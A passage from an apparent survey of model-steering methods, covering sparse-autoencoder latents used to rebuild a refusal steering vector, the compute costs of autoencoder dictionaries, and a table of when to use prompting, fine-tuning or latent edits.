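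*SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* reports partial success in using a few latents to rebuild a vector that controls whether a model refuses requests. The rebuilt vector worked better than the original and nearly as well as one optimised for the task, without lowering the model's MMLU score. Three latents gave the closest copy, but four gave the best steering, so here too the distance between vectors was an imperfect guide to their effect.

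According to the post, this result may not be robust. It comes from one model, and the results got worse with either more or fewer latents. The original vector was also not trained on the model's output and may have been poor to start with. Removing noise from a rough vector is easier than explaining a filter already trained to fit the output closely.

### Costs and access

*Methodological disaster zone*, by a co-author of AxBench, estimates that the computation to train the first Gemma Scope would cost between $210,000 and $350,000. It argues that training one large autoencoder costs as much as training thousands of small supervised models. But the estimate covers hundreds of autoencoders, which anyone can download for free. The autoencoders for regular expressions took nine GPU hours. Cost therefore matters mainly to someone who needs a general dictionary for a model that doesn't have one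 yet.

Someone who can reach a model only through a company's interface usually can't read or change its activations, so they are limited to prompting and whatever fine-tuning the company offers. Someone with full access still has to do some engineering to run the edited model. Adding the same vector at every token amounts to one extra bias term, while an edit that depends on latents needs additional code that runs at every step of generation.

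Prompting is normally the first thing to try, since it takes minutes and did best in most of the comparisons on larger models. It is less suitable if users can persuade the model to ignore the instruction, or if the prompt already contains more rules than the model can follow. Ordinary fine-tuning makes sense when the model has to learn a new skill, as in the arithmetic tests where LoRA did better than representation fine-tuning.

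| Situation | Try first | If that isn't enough | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows what causes a behaviour | Search the training data, and compare latents between cases with and without the behaviour | Natural language autoencoders, or tracing with transcoders | Whether changing the suspected cause changes the behaviour on new text |
| The behaviour is known and there are plenty of examples | An instruction in the prompt | A filter with a KL term; fine-tuning if the model lacks the skill | Unrelated tasks, and requests that resemble the examples but need the old behaviour |
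| There are very few labelled examples | An instruction with those examples in the prompt, or automatic generation of more | A latent with a clear effect on the output, or a trained vector restricted to a few latents | Whether phrases from the examples appear in other answers, and whether the latent misses obvious cases |
| One model needs many different behaviours | Separate instructions for each use | Latents from a released dictionary, with filters for behaviours it lacks | Edits used together as well as one at a time |
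| Someone has to explain the edit | An instruction, which anyone can read | An edit to a few latents that people have examined | How much of the effect remains when only the explained part of the edit is applied |
| Fine-tuning teaches an unwanted lesson | Examples of the right behaviour | Removing the unwanted concepts during training, as in CAFT | Other unwanted behaviour that nobody blocked |
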